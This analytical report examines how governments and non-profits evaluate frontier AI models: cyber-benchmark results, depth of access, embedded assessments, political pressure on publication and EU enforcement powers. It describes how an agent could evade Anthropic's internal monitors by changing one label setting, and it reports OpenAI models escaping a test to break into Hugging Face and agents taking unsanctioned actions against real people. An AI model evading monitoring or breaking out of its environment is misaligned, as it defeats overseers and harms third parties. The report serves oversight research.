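UK AISI and CAISI (2026) reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the leading American models, which the assessment did not name, averaged 76.2%. The most severe outcome on ExploitBench is *arbitrary code execution*, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. K3 did not achieve it in any of 41 tasks, while the leading models achieved it in an average of 20.

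The institutes also tested K3 on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack fully. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models, so "significantly below" the frontier was an accurate summary. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Someone defending a small, badly protected network might care more about that success than about the ranking.

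The joint result rests on less evidence than CAISI's earlier ones. The institutes ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted K3, and K3's combined cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone. The institutes disclosed this and gave the score a wider margin of error.

### Why the British lag is shorter

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. This estimate measures something different from CAISI's eight months, though it looks more favourable to Chinese developers.

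UK AISI measured only hacking ability, and the two ends of its range come from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months before it. On the simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. UK AISI treats the networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks the hacking skill for the next step or loses its way over a long attack.

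The British range is also for a different model, GLM-5.2, while CAISI's eight-month estimate is for V4 Pro, which is older and weaker. When UK AISI tested V4 Pro on the short tasks, the model matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability when it came out. V4 Pro's lag on The Last Ones must therefore have been more than seven months, which is longer than the top of the published range.

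CAISI and UK AISI agree closely when they compare the same model in the same field. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at hacking, and UK AISI found the same on its short tasks. The agreement is more convincing because the institutes used largely different tasks. They also used different token budgets, which can change results, but UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro still matched the same American models when it raised its budget twentyfold.

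### Criticisms of the V4 Pro evaluation

The most specific criticism came from Brand and Lambert (2026) in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a post in their newsletter on open models. They argued that three benchmarks explain the large gap in the combined score, and that each has a problem. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond and extrapolated the rest, PortBench is private, and CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard.

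CAISI's weighting probably made V4 Pro look further behind the frontier than equal weights for every benchmark would have. CAISI gave each domain a fifth of the weight and split it equally among the domain's benchmarks. CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 are each alone in their domains, so each gets a full fifth, while PortBench, one of two in its domain, gets a tenth. Those three therefore carry half the weight. With equal weights, they would have carried a third, since nine benchmarks were used to test V4 Pro.

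But these three deserve attention because V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored at least 90% on GPQA-Diamond and the mathematics tests, which is too high to show how far apart the models are. The change in ARC-AGI-2 scoring makes the results hard to compare with the public leaderboard, but it doesn't favour the American models because CAISI applied it to every model it tested. The extrapolated hacking score is a more serious weakness, because CAISI estimated it with the same statistical model that it then used for the combined score and gave no margin of error.

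The fixed suite only partly addresses the complaint about the choice of tests. It would stop CAISI from dropping benchmarks after seeing V4 Pro's results, but someone could still design a suite in advance that suits American models. The evaluation also cites no dated public record that outsiders could use to confirm the commitment.

Brand and Lambert also object to the simple scaffold, which gives the model a command line and a loop with a fixed token budget. They think CAISI should have used each model's preferred tools, because developers train their models to work in richer software such as Claude Code. Using those tools would probably raise the scores of both American and Chinese models, but it is hard to say whose would rise more. Brand thinks open models are closer to the frontier than Lambert does.

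One objection is that an American agency has reasons to find American models ahead. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* commented that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". There is some evidence that politics affects what CAISI publishes. In the Just Security article, a former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results went unpublished for months because Commerce Department leaders could not decide what to do. CAISI's interest in whether models repeat Chinese Communist Party narratives also comes from American policy and has little to do with measuring ability.

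Political interference with the V4 Pro scores themselves seems unlikely. CAISI reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, which is awkward for American companies. And people with no connection to CAISI have arrived at similar lags:

- Brand and Lambert cite an index by the research group Epoch AI that has put the gap at 3 to 7 months since R1.
- ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* reported the company's own estimate of 3 to 6 months and added that "we think it feels further".
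- Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November 2026 that Epoch AI put GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.
- 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, from December 2026, gives about six and a half months across dozens of tests.

Eight months is at or slightly above the high end of this range. Some of the estimates share benchmarks, so they are not fully independent. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who supports American export controls, argues in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* that V4 is not evidence that the gap is shrinking. DeepSeek's own estimate is more persuasive than his argument because DeepSeek had a strong incentive to make the lag look small.

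The claim that the gap is *widening* has much less support. In its text, CAISI says only that the American frontier tends to lead by roughly eight months. The Decoder, like Brand and Lambert, took the widening from CAISI's chart, where the American and Chinese trend lines move apart. The Decoder also pointed out that the index from the testing company Artificial Analysis shows a roughly constant gap. Both charts can be right about the distance in time, because if American models improve faster than before, a Chinese developer that stays eight months behind will trail by more points each year.

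Chinese state media have drawn the opposite conclusion from other measurements. According to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), the performance gap had fallen to around 3 per cent by October, the lowest on record. A gap that small is consistent with a lag of many months. In CAISI's own results for April, V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by an average of only 3.4 percentage points across the five science and mathematics benchmarks. Those five results, quoted accurately but on their own, could have been used to argue that China had nearly caught up.

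### The trade-off with held-out tests

Held-out tests protect against this kind of selection and against contamination, but they require more trust in the evaluator. Anyone can download SWE-Bench Verified, re-run V4 Pro and look for broken tasks, but nobody outside CAISI can do that with PortBench. If PortBench's hidden checks rejected correct programs, or its software handled one developer's models badly, outsiders would see only a low score. In the V4 Pro evaluation, CAISI described PortBench in one sentence and promised a fuller account later.

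ARC-AGI-2 provides a partial check on the PortBench result, since the foundation behind it has no obvious stake in whether American or Chinese models do better. On the held-out sets, V4 Pro scored 46% against GPT-5.5's 79% on ARC-AGI-2, and 44% against 78% on PortBench. If a fault peculiar to PortBench had caused the gap there, its similarity to the gap on ARC-AGI-2 would be an odd coincidence. But the two tests measure different skills, so this doesn't confirm that PortBench is a sound test of programming.

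Held-out questions can also leak when they are used. CAISI downloaded the Chinese models in the GLM-5.2 report and ran them on its own servers, where the developers could not see the questions. It reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, so it had to send every question to outside servers. There is no evidence that either company trained on the questions, and contracts may forbid it. But the questions are better protected from the Chinese developers than from the American ones, and they will become less secret each time CAISI reuses them.

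Chinese models don't always do worse on unseen tasks. In November 2026 the Israeli company A Security tested seven models on web applications it had generated for the test and planted with known flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, more than any of the five American models. GLM 5.3 found 86% per run, level with the best American model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test included no Anthropic model, and every model worked inside A Security's own product, which gave it a list of leads to follow. Following leads is a much narrower job than breaking into a browser or crossing a network, and the American advantage may be largest where a model has to decide for itself what to try.

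An evaluator can reduce the need for trust while keeping its current test secret. It can publish a few sample tasks, release old tasks when it replaces them, or let a second institute inspect the full set and run it independently. CAISI and UK AISI already work together closely enough to share a full task set this way, but a British check would probably not satisfy readers in Beijing. A Chinese developer that doubts a PortBench score cannot check it, although it could build its own held-out benchmark and invite others to run their models on it.

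## How much of a model and its developer can evaluators see?

CAISI had the files of DeepSeek V4 Pro but could reach GPT-5.5 only through servers run by others. Evaluators describe such differences in terms from software testing. *Black-box* access lets them only send inputs and read outputs, *white-box* access lets them inspect and alter everything inside the model, and *grey-box* access is anything in between.

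Two papers from January 2026 divide access more finely. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access to the model, information about it and time to test it. Brundage and colleagues add access to the company's records and staff, and consider how much confidence each depth of access can support. But Charnock and colleagues class access to a model's written reasoning as black-box, while Brundage and colleagues class it as grey-box, so readers can't infer exactly what an evaluator saw from the phrase "grey-box access" alone.

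### From the public interface to the weights

The shallowest access is the product any customer can buy. With it, an evaluator can test what ordinary users can get from the model and how well its safeguards hold. But if the model refuses to write a working attack, the evaluator can't tell whether the model could have written one. Developers also limit how many requests a customer may send, which can leave too few attempts for a precise estimate. And the evaluator can't start until the model is on sale, when customers already have access to any dangerous ability the test finds.

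A developer can keep refusals from interfering with tests by switching off its filters and supplying a *helpful-only* version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse. If this version succeeds at a task, evaluators know the ability exists, but a failure shows only that their prompts didn't work. They can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so thousands of ordinary test questions could miss, for example, a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger.

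Most frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers often hide the raw text from customers. An evaluator who can read it has a better chance of telling whether a model failed because it lacked the skill, misunderstood the task or chose not to help, though even the raw text may leave out part of what the model is doing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR see the raw reasoning of their most capable internal models. This was a marked change from January, when Brundage and colleagues wrote that evaluators rarely if ever got this access and that some earlier pilots had supplied only fixed examples.

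Before a model writes each word, it calculates a probability for every word that could come next. Access to these numbers can save an evaluator a lot of testing. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time. An evaluator who can see only the answers would need about 100 attempts to estimate that figure to within 9 percentage points, but one who can see the probabilities can get it from a single request. This helps much less with a simulated cyberattack, where the outcome depends on thousands of choices in sequence.

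*Fine-tuning* access lets evaluators train the model further on their own examples. This can remove refusals and reveal skills that prompting missed, so a failure after fine-tuning is better evidence that the model lacks the ability. A success is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned the skill from the evaluators' examples. Fine-tuning tests are most useful for models that outsiders can also modify, including all open-weight models.

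White-box access covers the model's weights, the numbers set in training, and its *activations*, the intermediate values it computes while handling a request. An evaluator can build a detector for activation patterns associated with lying, or alter the activations to see whether a concealed ability appears. Researchers have used these methods on open-weight models to find harmful behaviour that questioning alone missed. But according to Charnock and colleagues, no external evaluator had tried full white-box testing on a closed model by January 2026. Evaluators have therefore had to learn these methods on open-weight models, most of which are some months behind the frontier.

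One way around this is a *secure enclave*, protected hardware that can hide the developer's model from the evaluator and the evaluator's questions from the developer. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and UK AISI have tried software for this with the non-profit OpenMined, though only on small systems not in commercial use.

### Training records and internal documents

An evaluator needs documents to learn what the developer trained the model on and how hard it looked for dangerous abilities, because even complete access to the weights would not show these things. A list of the hazardous topics that the developer removed from the training data suggests where to probe. Full transcripts of the developer's own tests are more useful, because they show whether the developer searched seriously before reporting that it found no dangerous ability, or only tried a few half-hearted prompts.

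Developers have shared such material unevenly. For one evaluation, OpenAI gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. The statement is mildly reassuring, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it. Anthropic shared more in March 2026, when it gave METR an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, along with other materials. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) judged that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly but that some parts needed more analysis.

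Anthropic and OpenAI have also told UK AISI and CAISI a good deal about their safeguards, including how the filters work, what weaknesses the companies already know of and what scores the filters give particular requests. Companies have shared much less about their training data. Charnock and colleagues found no frontier company that had given evaluators more than basic information, such as which topics the data included or left out, but their review relied on public sources, so companies may have shared more in private.

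Evaluators can't answer some questions by examining a single model, however closely. A developer usually has many models at once, including research models that only its staff use and versions adapted for particular customers. Brundage and colleagues warn that an evaluator may correctly find that the flagship product is well controlled but miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company. To learn that the other system exists, the evaluator needs internal records or conversations with staff.

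### How long do evaluators get?

Companies can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. UK AISI and the non-profit Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no frontier company that had given external evaluators more than 20 business days.

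With three weeks or less, evaluators mostly have to run tests they already have. They have little time to build a scaffold suited to the new model, design a test for an unexpected ability or repeat runs that failed for technical reasons. Such failures are common. Brundage and colleagues describe faults in developers' interfaces that show up only after hours of testing, and request limits low enough to delay the work. Deeper access doesn't necessarily help an evaluator who is short of time, because reading internal documents and setting up white-box methods also take time.

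Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance that combine access with time.

| Level of assurance | Typical length | Access | What evaluators could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Interface to several versions, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed systems |
| Moderate | Months | Partial view of internals; test logs; staff interviews | Problems in anything they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
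| High | Several years | Full view of all models; authority to examine anything | Deception that also compromises the monitoring |
| Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; short-notice inspections; several separate teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

UK AISI had only a few days with Sonnet 4.5, which was too short for even the lowest level. According to the January paper, the top two levels were not yet feasible, and a moderate assessment would cost $1 million or more, though the paper calls its estimates very uncertain. Ten assessments at $1 million each would use up CAISI's annual budget of about $10 million.

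### The same name, a different model

Evaluators who start earlier have more time before a release, but the developer may also change the model more before customers get it. Evaluators can reduce this problem by repeating a few important tests on the final version, if the developer supplies it in time.

UK AISI's two sets of results for Claude Mythos Preview show how much the version tested can matter. In April 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model had completed The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts, getting through 22 steps on average. It never completed Cooling Tower, a second range that simulates an industrial control system. UK AISI then received a newer checkpoint of the same model. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this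 checkpoint had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

The rise from three completions to six is weak evidence of improvement on its own. Two models that each had a 45% chance of success on each attempt would differ by three or more completions in about a quarter of comparisons. The first completions of Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely. A larger token budget doesn't explain the change, because UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens in both rounds. UK AISI concluded that its estimates can change meaningfully with later versions of the same model.

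According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Anthropic also gave the newer checkpoint to its partners, the roughly 50 companies allowed to use the model. Anyone who judged the partners' version by the April results would have underestimated it. Test results can also overestimate a model if the developer adds safeguards or removes an ability after the evaluators have finished. The label "Claude Mythos Preview" is therefore too imprecise for a test result, and an evaluator needs to record which checkpoint it tested and when.

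### Open-weight and closed models

This is much less of a problem with open-weight models. An evaluator can keep the downloaded files, confirm that they have not changed and repeat a test years later. The evaluator can also read the activations, fine-tune the model and try to remove the safeguards, without a deadline. But these advantages depend on having the files, and Kimi K3's were not yet due for release when UK AISI and CAISI tested it.

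An evaluator testing an open-weight model also has to pay for its own hardware. It may learn no more about the training than it would with a closed model, since developers can publish weights without publishing the training data or logs. Customers often use an open-weight model through a hosting company that adds its own filters or runs a compressed copy, so testing the published weights on the evaluator's own servers may not show what those customers get.

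With a closed model, the evaluator depends on the developer to supply the right version and keep it the same throughout the test. Brundage and colleagues report that providers sometimes switch to compressed or weaker models without notice when their servers are overloaded, and that updates in the middle of an evaluation have invalidated earlier results. Such changes can happen without any intent to mislead, and an evaluator who sees scores fall partway through a test may have no way to find out why.

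Statistical checks can help evaluators notice when a developer switches models. A model's outputs have a recognisable pattern, or *fingerprint*, and an early tool called stampr-AI monitors interfaces for changes in it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors at the moderate level to use similar signatures to confirm that the model they tested is the one customers receive. A changed fingerprint would alert the evaluator to a switch, but it wouldn't show whether the new version was more dangerous, so the evaluator would still have to ask the developer.

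According to Brundage and colleagues, companies often decline to promise that they will keep an evaluator's held-out questions out of the next model's training data.

### Working inside the developer

In an *embedded assessment*, independent evaluators get the kind of access an employee has to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. METR carried out the first at a frontier developer, Anthropic. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. An Anthropic employee had suggested the idea, and METR published its account on 26 March 2026.

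The evaluator found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. In the most striking one, described in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), the monitoring covered only activity labelled as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. An agent could remove the label by changing a single setting and then work largely unwatched. A separate bug left some helper agents unmonitored, and simple jailbreaks worked very well against the monitors.

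METR called the labelling flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Testing the model through an interface would not have revealed it, nor would access to the weights, because the fault was in the software around the model. But the pilot covered only part of the monitoring. METR doesn't report testing what happens after a monitor raises an alarm, such as whether a person looks at the alert in time to stop the agent.

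A second embedded assessment followed an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, planned to spend two days investigating at OpenAI but stayed for six. They had roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to read, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost about $400,000 to run. Even on site, they could not see everything an employee could, and they were unable to question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

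Charnock and her or his co-authors, most of them at the research organisation GovAI, argue that developers should begin hosting such assessments now.

They want evaluators to see as much as the company's own risk assessors do, to work continuously, and to publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The work needs to be continuous because companies keep changing their internal systems, so a finding about monitoring can be out of date within weeks. They would start with the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can access, and tests of whether models behave as intended during training and use.

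Evaluators with standing access could plausibly help prevent accidents, but there is little evidence that they do. METR's pilot found real flaws before anyone is known to have exploited them, but it was carried out by one person at one company. It is easier to accept that such evaluators could respond faster after an accident, because they would already have contracts, passes and a working knowledge of the systems.

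Developers' most obvious worry is theft, and embedded assessments reduce one risk of it while increasing another. Remote access to a model's internals requires sending credentials over the internet, and an attacker who stole them might be able to copy the weights. An evaluator who uses a company laptop in a supervised room poses less of that risk, but may overhear conversations and pick up know-how that would be valuable to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping evaluators away from unrelated work and making them wait before they join a rival. Some senior American bank examiners already have to wait a year before working for a bank they have supervised. Under a similar rule, an evaluator might be less of a risk than an employee who can go straight to a competitor.

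Legal exposure is harder to remove. A court once ordered the American bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could also order the release of an evaluator's notes. While assessments are voluntary, a company can avoid this risk by refusing one. Redaction and confidentiality agreements help, but an assessment is of little use to others unless it can include findings that embarrass the developer.

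In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to hosting embedded evaluators, although the companies still decide what those evaluators may see. Hosting them takes staff time, but companies of this size can probably manage that, since they already vet new employees and issue them with laptops. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", so preventing even one such incident could save enough to justify a lot of supervision. The shortage of qualified evaluators is likely to be a tighter limit. Non-profits carried out both of the first assessments, and each person they place permanently inside a developer leaves one fewer to test models before release.

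## How independent is an evaluator that tests by permission?

Government evaluators depend on developers' permission, much as evaluators embedded in a developer's offices do. UK AISI and CAISI receive closed models under voluntary agreements, so a developer can legally withhold a model. Evaluators in this position have to stay on good terms with the companies they test. As the events of autumn 2026 showed, they may also need the goodwill of those companies' home government.

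### What the agreements cover

By May 2026 CAISI had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. The British arrangements sound similar. The Indian Express reported in October that UK AISI receives models before deployment, assesses their capabilities and risks, and contributes to international safety standards.

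These descriptions cover what the evaluator receives, but not who controls what it publishes. A developer's right to comment on a draft would do little harm if the evaluator decided the final text. A right to delay publication for a few weeks would be reasonable if the report described a weakness that attackers could use. But if a developer could block publication, readers would see only the results the developer allowed.

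Developers fixed safety problems that UK AISI and CAISI found before release, so they do see some findings before the public does. That doesn't mean they can edit the conclusions.

### What could an evaluator lose?

An evaluator that publishes an unwelcome result could lose access to the developer's next model. The developer could instead grant access but allow fewer days of testing or withhold the version without refusals. Outsiders would notice a complete denial of access much sooner than a shorter test.

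The documented constraints on government evaluators concern access and timing. Developers decide which version of a model to share and for how long, and governments have delayed results or intervened between a developer and a foreign evaluator. Evaluators may also soften their findings to protect their access, but this is only a suspicion. They do have an incentive to do so, especially UK AISI, which depends on foreign companies for almost every model that matters to its work.

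The UK AI Security Institute has published some unwelcome results. Its *Incident Report* of 4 August 2026 disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one of the institute's own tests. Its September report on GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks was unflattering to OpenAI. These reports make it hard to believe that the institute suppresses everything a developer would dislike, but they don't rule out that it has withheld some results.

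Withdrawing access also harms the developer, which loses a source of independent support for its claims and may be suspected of hiding something. These risks protect evaluators best when several rival companies take part, because one company's absence is then easy to notice.

### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

The American government had already restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models before the dispute over British testing. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Hendrix, 2026, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, the company switched off both models for every customer.

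Anthropic then released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 9 September 2026) reported that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic announced that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the American government to widen access.

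UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, The Indian Express reported. He also pointed out that UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to Mint. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had given the institute no explanation. The letter and Bloomberg's report could both be true if Anthropic described the restriction without giving a reason. A rule that applied to every foreign organisation doesn't look like punishment for anything UK AISI had published.

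On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the American government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. An unnamed senior American official said the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models. An unnamed British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House didn't reply.

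The American reason makes some sense. A model that is very good at finding software flaws could find them in government systems, and testing it first would give officials time to fix them. That would justify a short delay but not a permanent refusal. UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, though, so an American review that finished even a week late could leave it no time to test a model before release.

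The official also told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Bloomberg's report, carried by Business Standard, called it a change of policy. Both accounts may be true, if Washington had always wanted to go first but had only recently asked developers to make Britain wait. UK AISI's early test of Astra doesn't resolve the question, because the Americans could have finished testing the model by then.

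It is also unclear which models the request affected. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September, but neither company had confirmed this. UK AISI could still test these models as an ordinary customer after release.

The British government did not publicly confirm or deny the request. It said in a statement that UK AISI "continues to work closely with the US government", OpenAI and Anthropic, and that no country could tackle the risks alone.

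The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed the request. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). The next day the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said UK AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said the tests followed work with developers and the American government.

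The minister's example, Gemini 4 Argon, is a Google model, but the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The example therefore didn't show that UK AISI had regained access to the models in dispute. The announcement didn't list every model under test, so outsiders couldn't tell from it whether Mythos 5.1 was among them.

NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III for helping to secure the access. Asked whether it would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Access that had to be restored partly through diplomacy is not a very secure basis for routine testing.

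### What do governments want from the results?

Governments have their own interests in how models perform. In June 2025 the American government said that CAISI would focus on improving the country's competitiveness and guarding against foreign threats (Investing News Network, *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*). CAISI therefore evaluates an industry that it also has instructions to support.

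Britain has no major AI developer to protect, but it wants influence. Prime Minister Andy Burnham promoted UK AISI at the United Nations in September as a leader in AI safety, and described Britain as an "honest broker" between other countries. A broker needs a reputation for fairness, which gives the institute a reason to be accurate. The role also gives British ministers two reasons to be careful about the message. Findings of serious danger make the institute look more important, and it could lose access if it quarrels openly with American companies.

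Rivalry with China can lead American officials to want different results from tests of a Chinese model. Those who want to show that the United States is winning would like the model to score badly, while those who want tighter export controls might prefer it to look dangerous. The critics of CAISI's DeepSeek V4 Pro report suspected the first motive.

An evaluator could bias a score by faking results, but its staff would have to lie and, with an open-weight model, would risk exposure when others repeated the test. Unequal effort is a more realistic danger. Staff who expect a foreign model to be weak may give up on it sooner, or spend less time finding out why its tools keep failing, which would make its score too low even if no one was dishonest. Running every model with the same scaffold and number of attempts reduces this danger.

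Political interests can affect the choice of what to test and publish much more easily than the results themselves, since this takes only a decision by a minister or senior official. CAISI's interest in Chinese Communist Party narratives is an example of a political choice of subject. The Commerce Department also reportedly held back the first DeepSeek results for months, an example of political control over timing.

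Secrecy has similar effects, because a rule that withholds findings attackers could use can also hide findings that are merely embarrassing, and outsiders can't tell which kind it is hiding.

Ministers' control over the evaluators became more visible in late 2026. On 12 October CNA carried a report by The Information, citing an unnamed White House official, that three senior officials from the American centre would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, according to an unnamed Commerce official, the Commerce Secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre. If the reports are right, Cairncross was helping to run the American evaluator when his office asked developers to withhold models from the British one.

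British ministers also influence publication. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Burnham asked UK AISI to publish a letter briefing him on the growing risks of AI. The letter was due out on 30 November, the day he set out plans to put AI safety at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency. The timing suited him, but that doesn't show the institute changed its views for him. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reported that Burnham himself told MPs the institute was not certain AI would outpace human oversight.

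Selective publication affects how readers should interpret silence. In another invented example, suppose there is a 30% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and the government that tests it publishes reassuring results 90% of the time but alarming ones only 50% of the time. If readers know about the test and the government publishes nothing, that silence is five times as likely if the model has the ability as if it does not. The probability that the model has the ability therefore rises from 30% to about 68%.

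Readers can infer much less from the same silence if they don't know whether a test took place. If there is a 60% chance that the government never tested the model, the probability rises only to about 35%. Evaluators could therefore make selective publication easier to detect by listing every model they test, even if they keep the results secret. Officials who want the option of withholding an awkward result have a reason to oppose such a list.

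### What European law allows

The EU, by contrast, doesn't require a developer's consent. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether a company is complying with the Act, if the information the Office has already requested is insufficient. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models, particularly after a formal alert from its panel of independent scientists. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

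*Article 92* allows the European Commission to request access through "APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API lets one program send requests to another. The request must give its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline, and state the fines for refusing. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. Before requesting access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.

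The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out detailed rules that go much further than the Article itself. Under these rules, access can include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the means to inspect and change the system while it runs. It can extend to everything the developer's employees can reach, which is at least as much as an embedded assessment provides.

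Several provisions deal with problems that evaluators have faced under voluntary arrangements. The Commission can set minimum speeds and capacity for the connection, so a developer can't slow the tests by limiting requests. It can order the developer to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, which helps keep test questions secret. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months.

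The rules also require the Commission to send a developer its preliminary findings before imposing a fine, and to allow at least 21 days for a written response. The developer can dispute the findings, but the Commission decides whether to impose the fine.

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million. A Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

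So far the Commission appears to have used the powers only to ask for information:

- The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, which may be when the Commission made them public. One set of questions covered security, external testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other concerned training data and copyright.
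- By October the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems. It had judged the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Legal experts disagreed about whether the Act covered the incidents.
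- On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies further questions. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that it wanted to know how many incidents had happened, which models had caused them, what had happened in Europe and what the companies had changed since.

ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and that investigations were possible. There is no sign in these accounts that the AI Office had ordered an evaluation under Article 92, so the office has not yet produced a test result to compare with UK AISI's or CAISI's.

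### Would compulsion produce better evidence?

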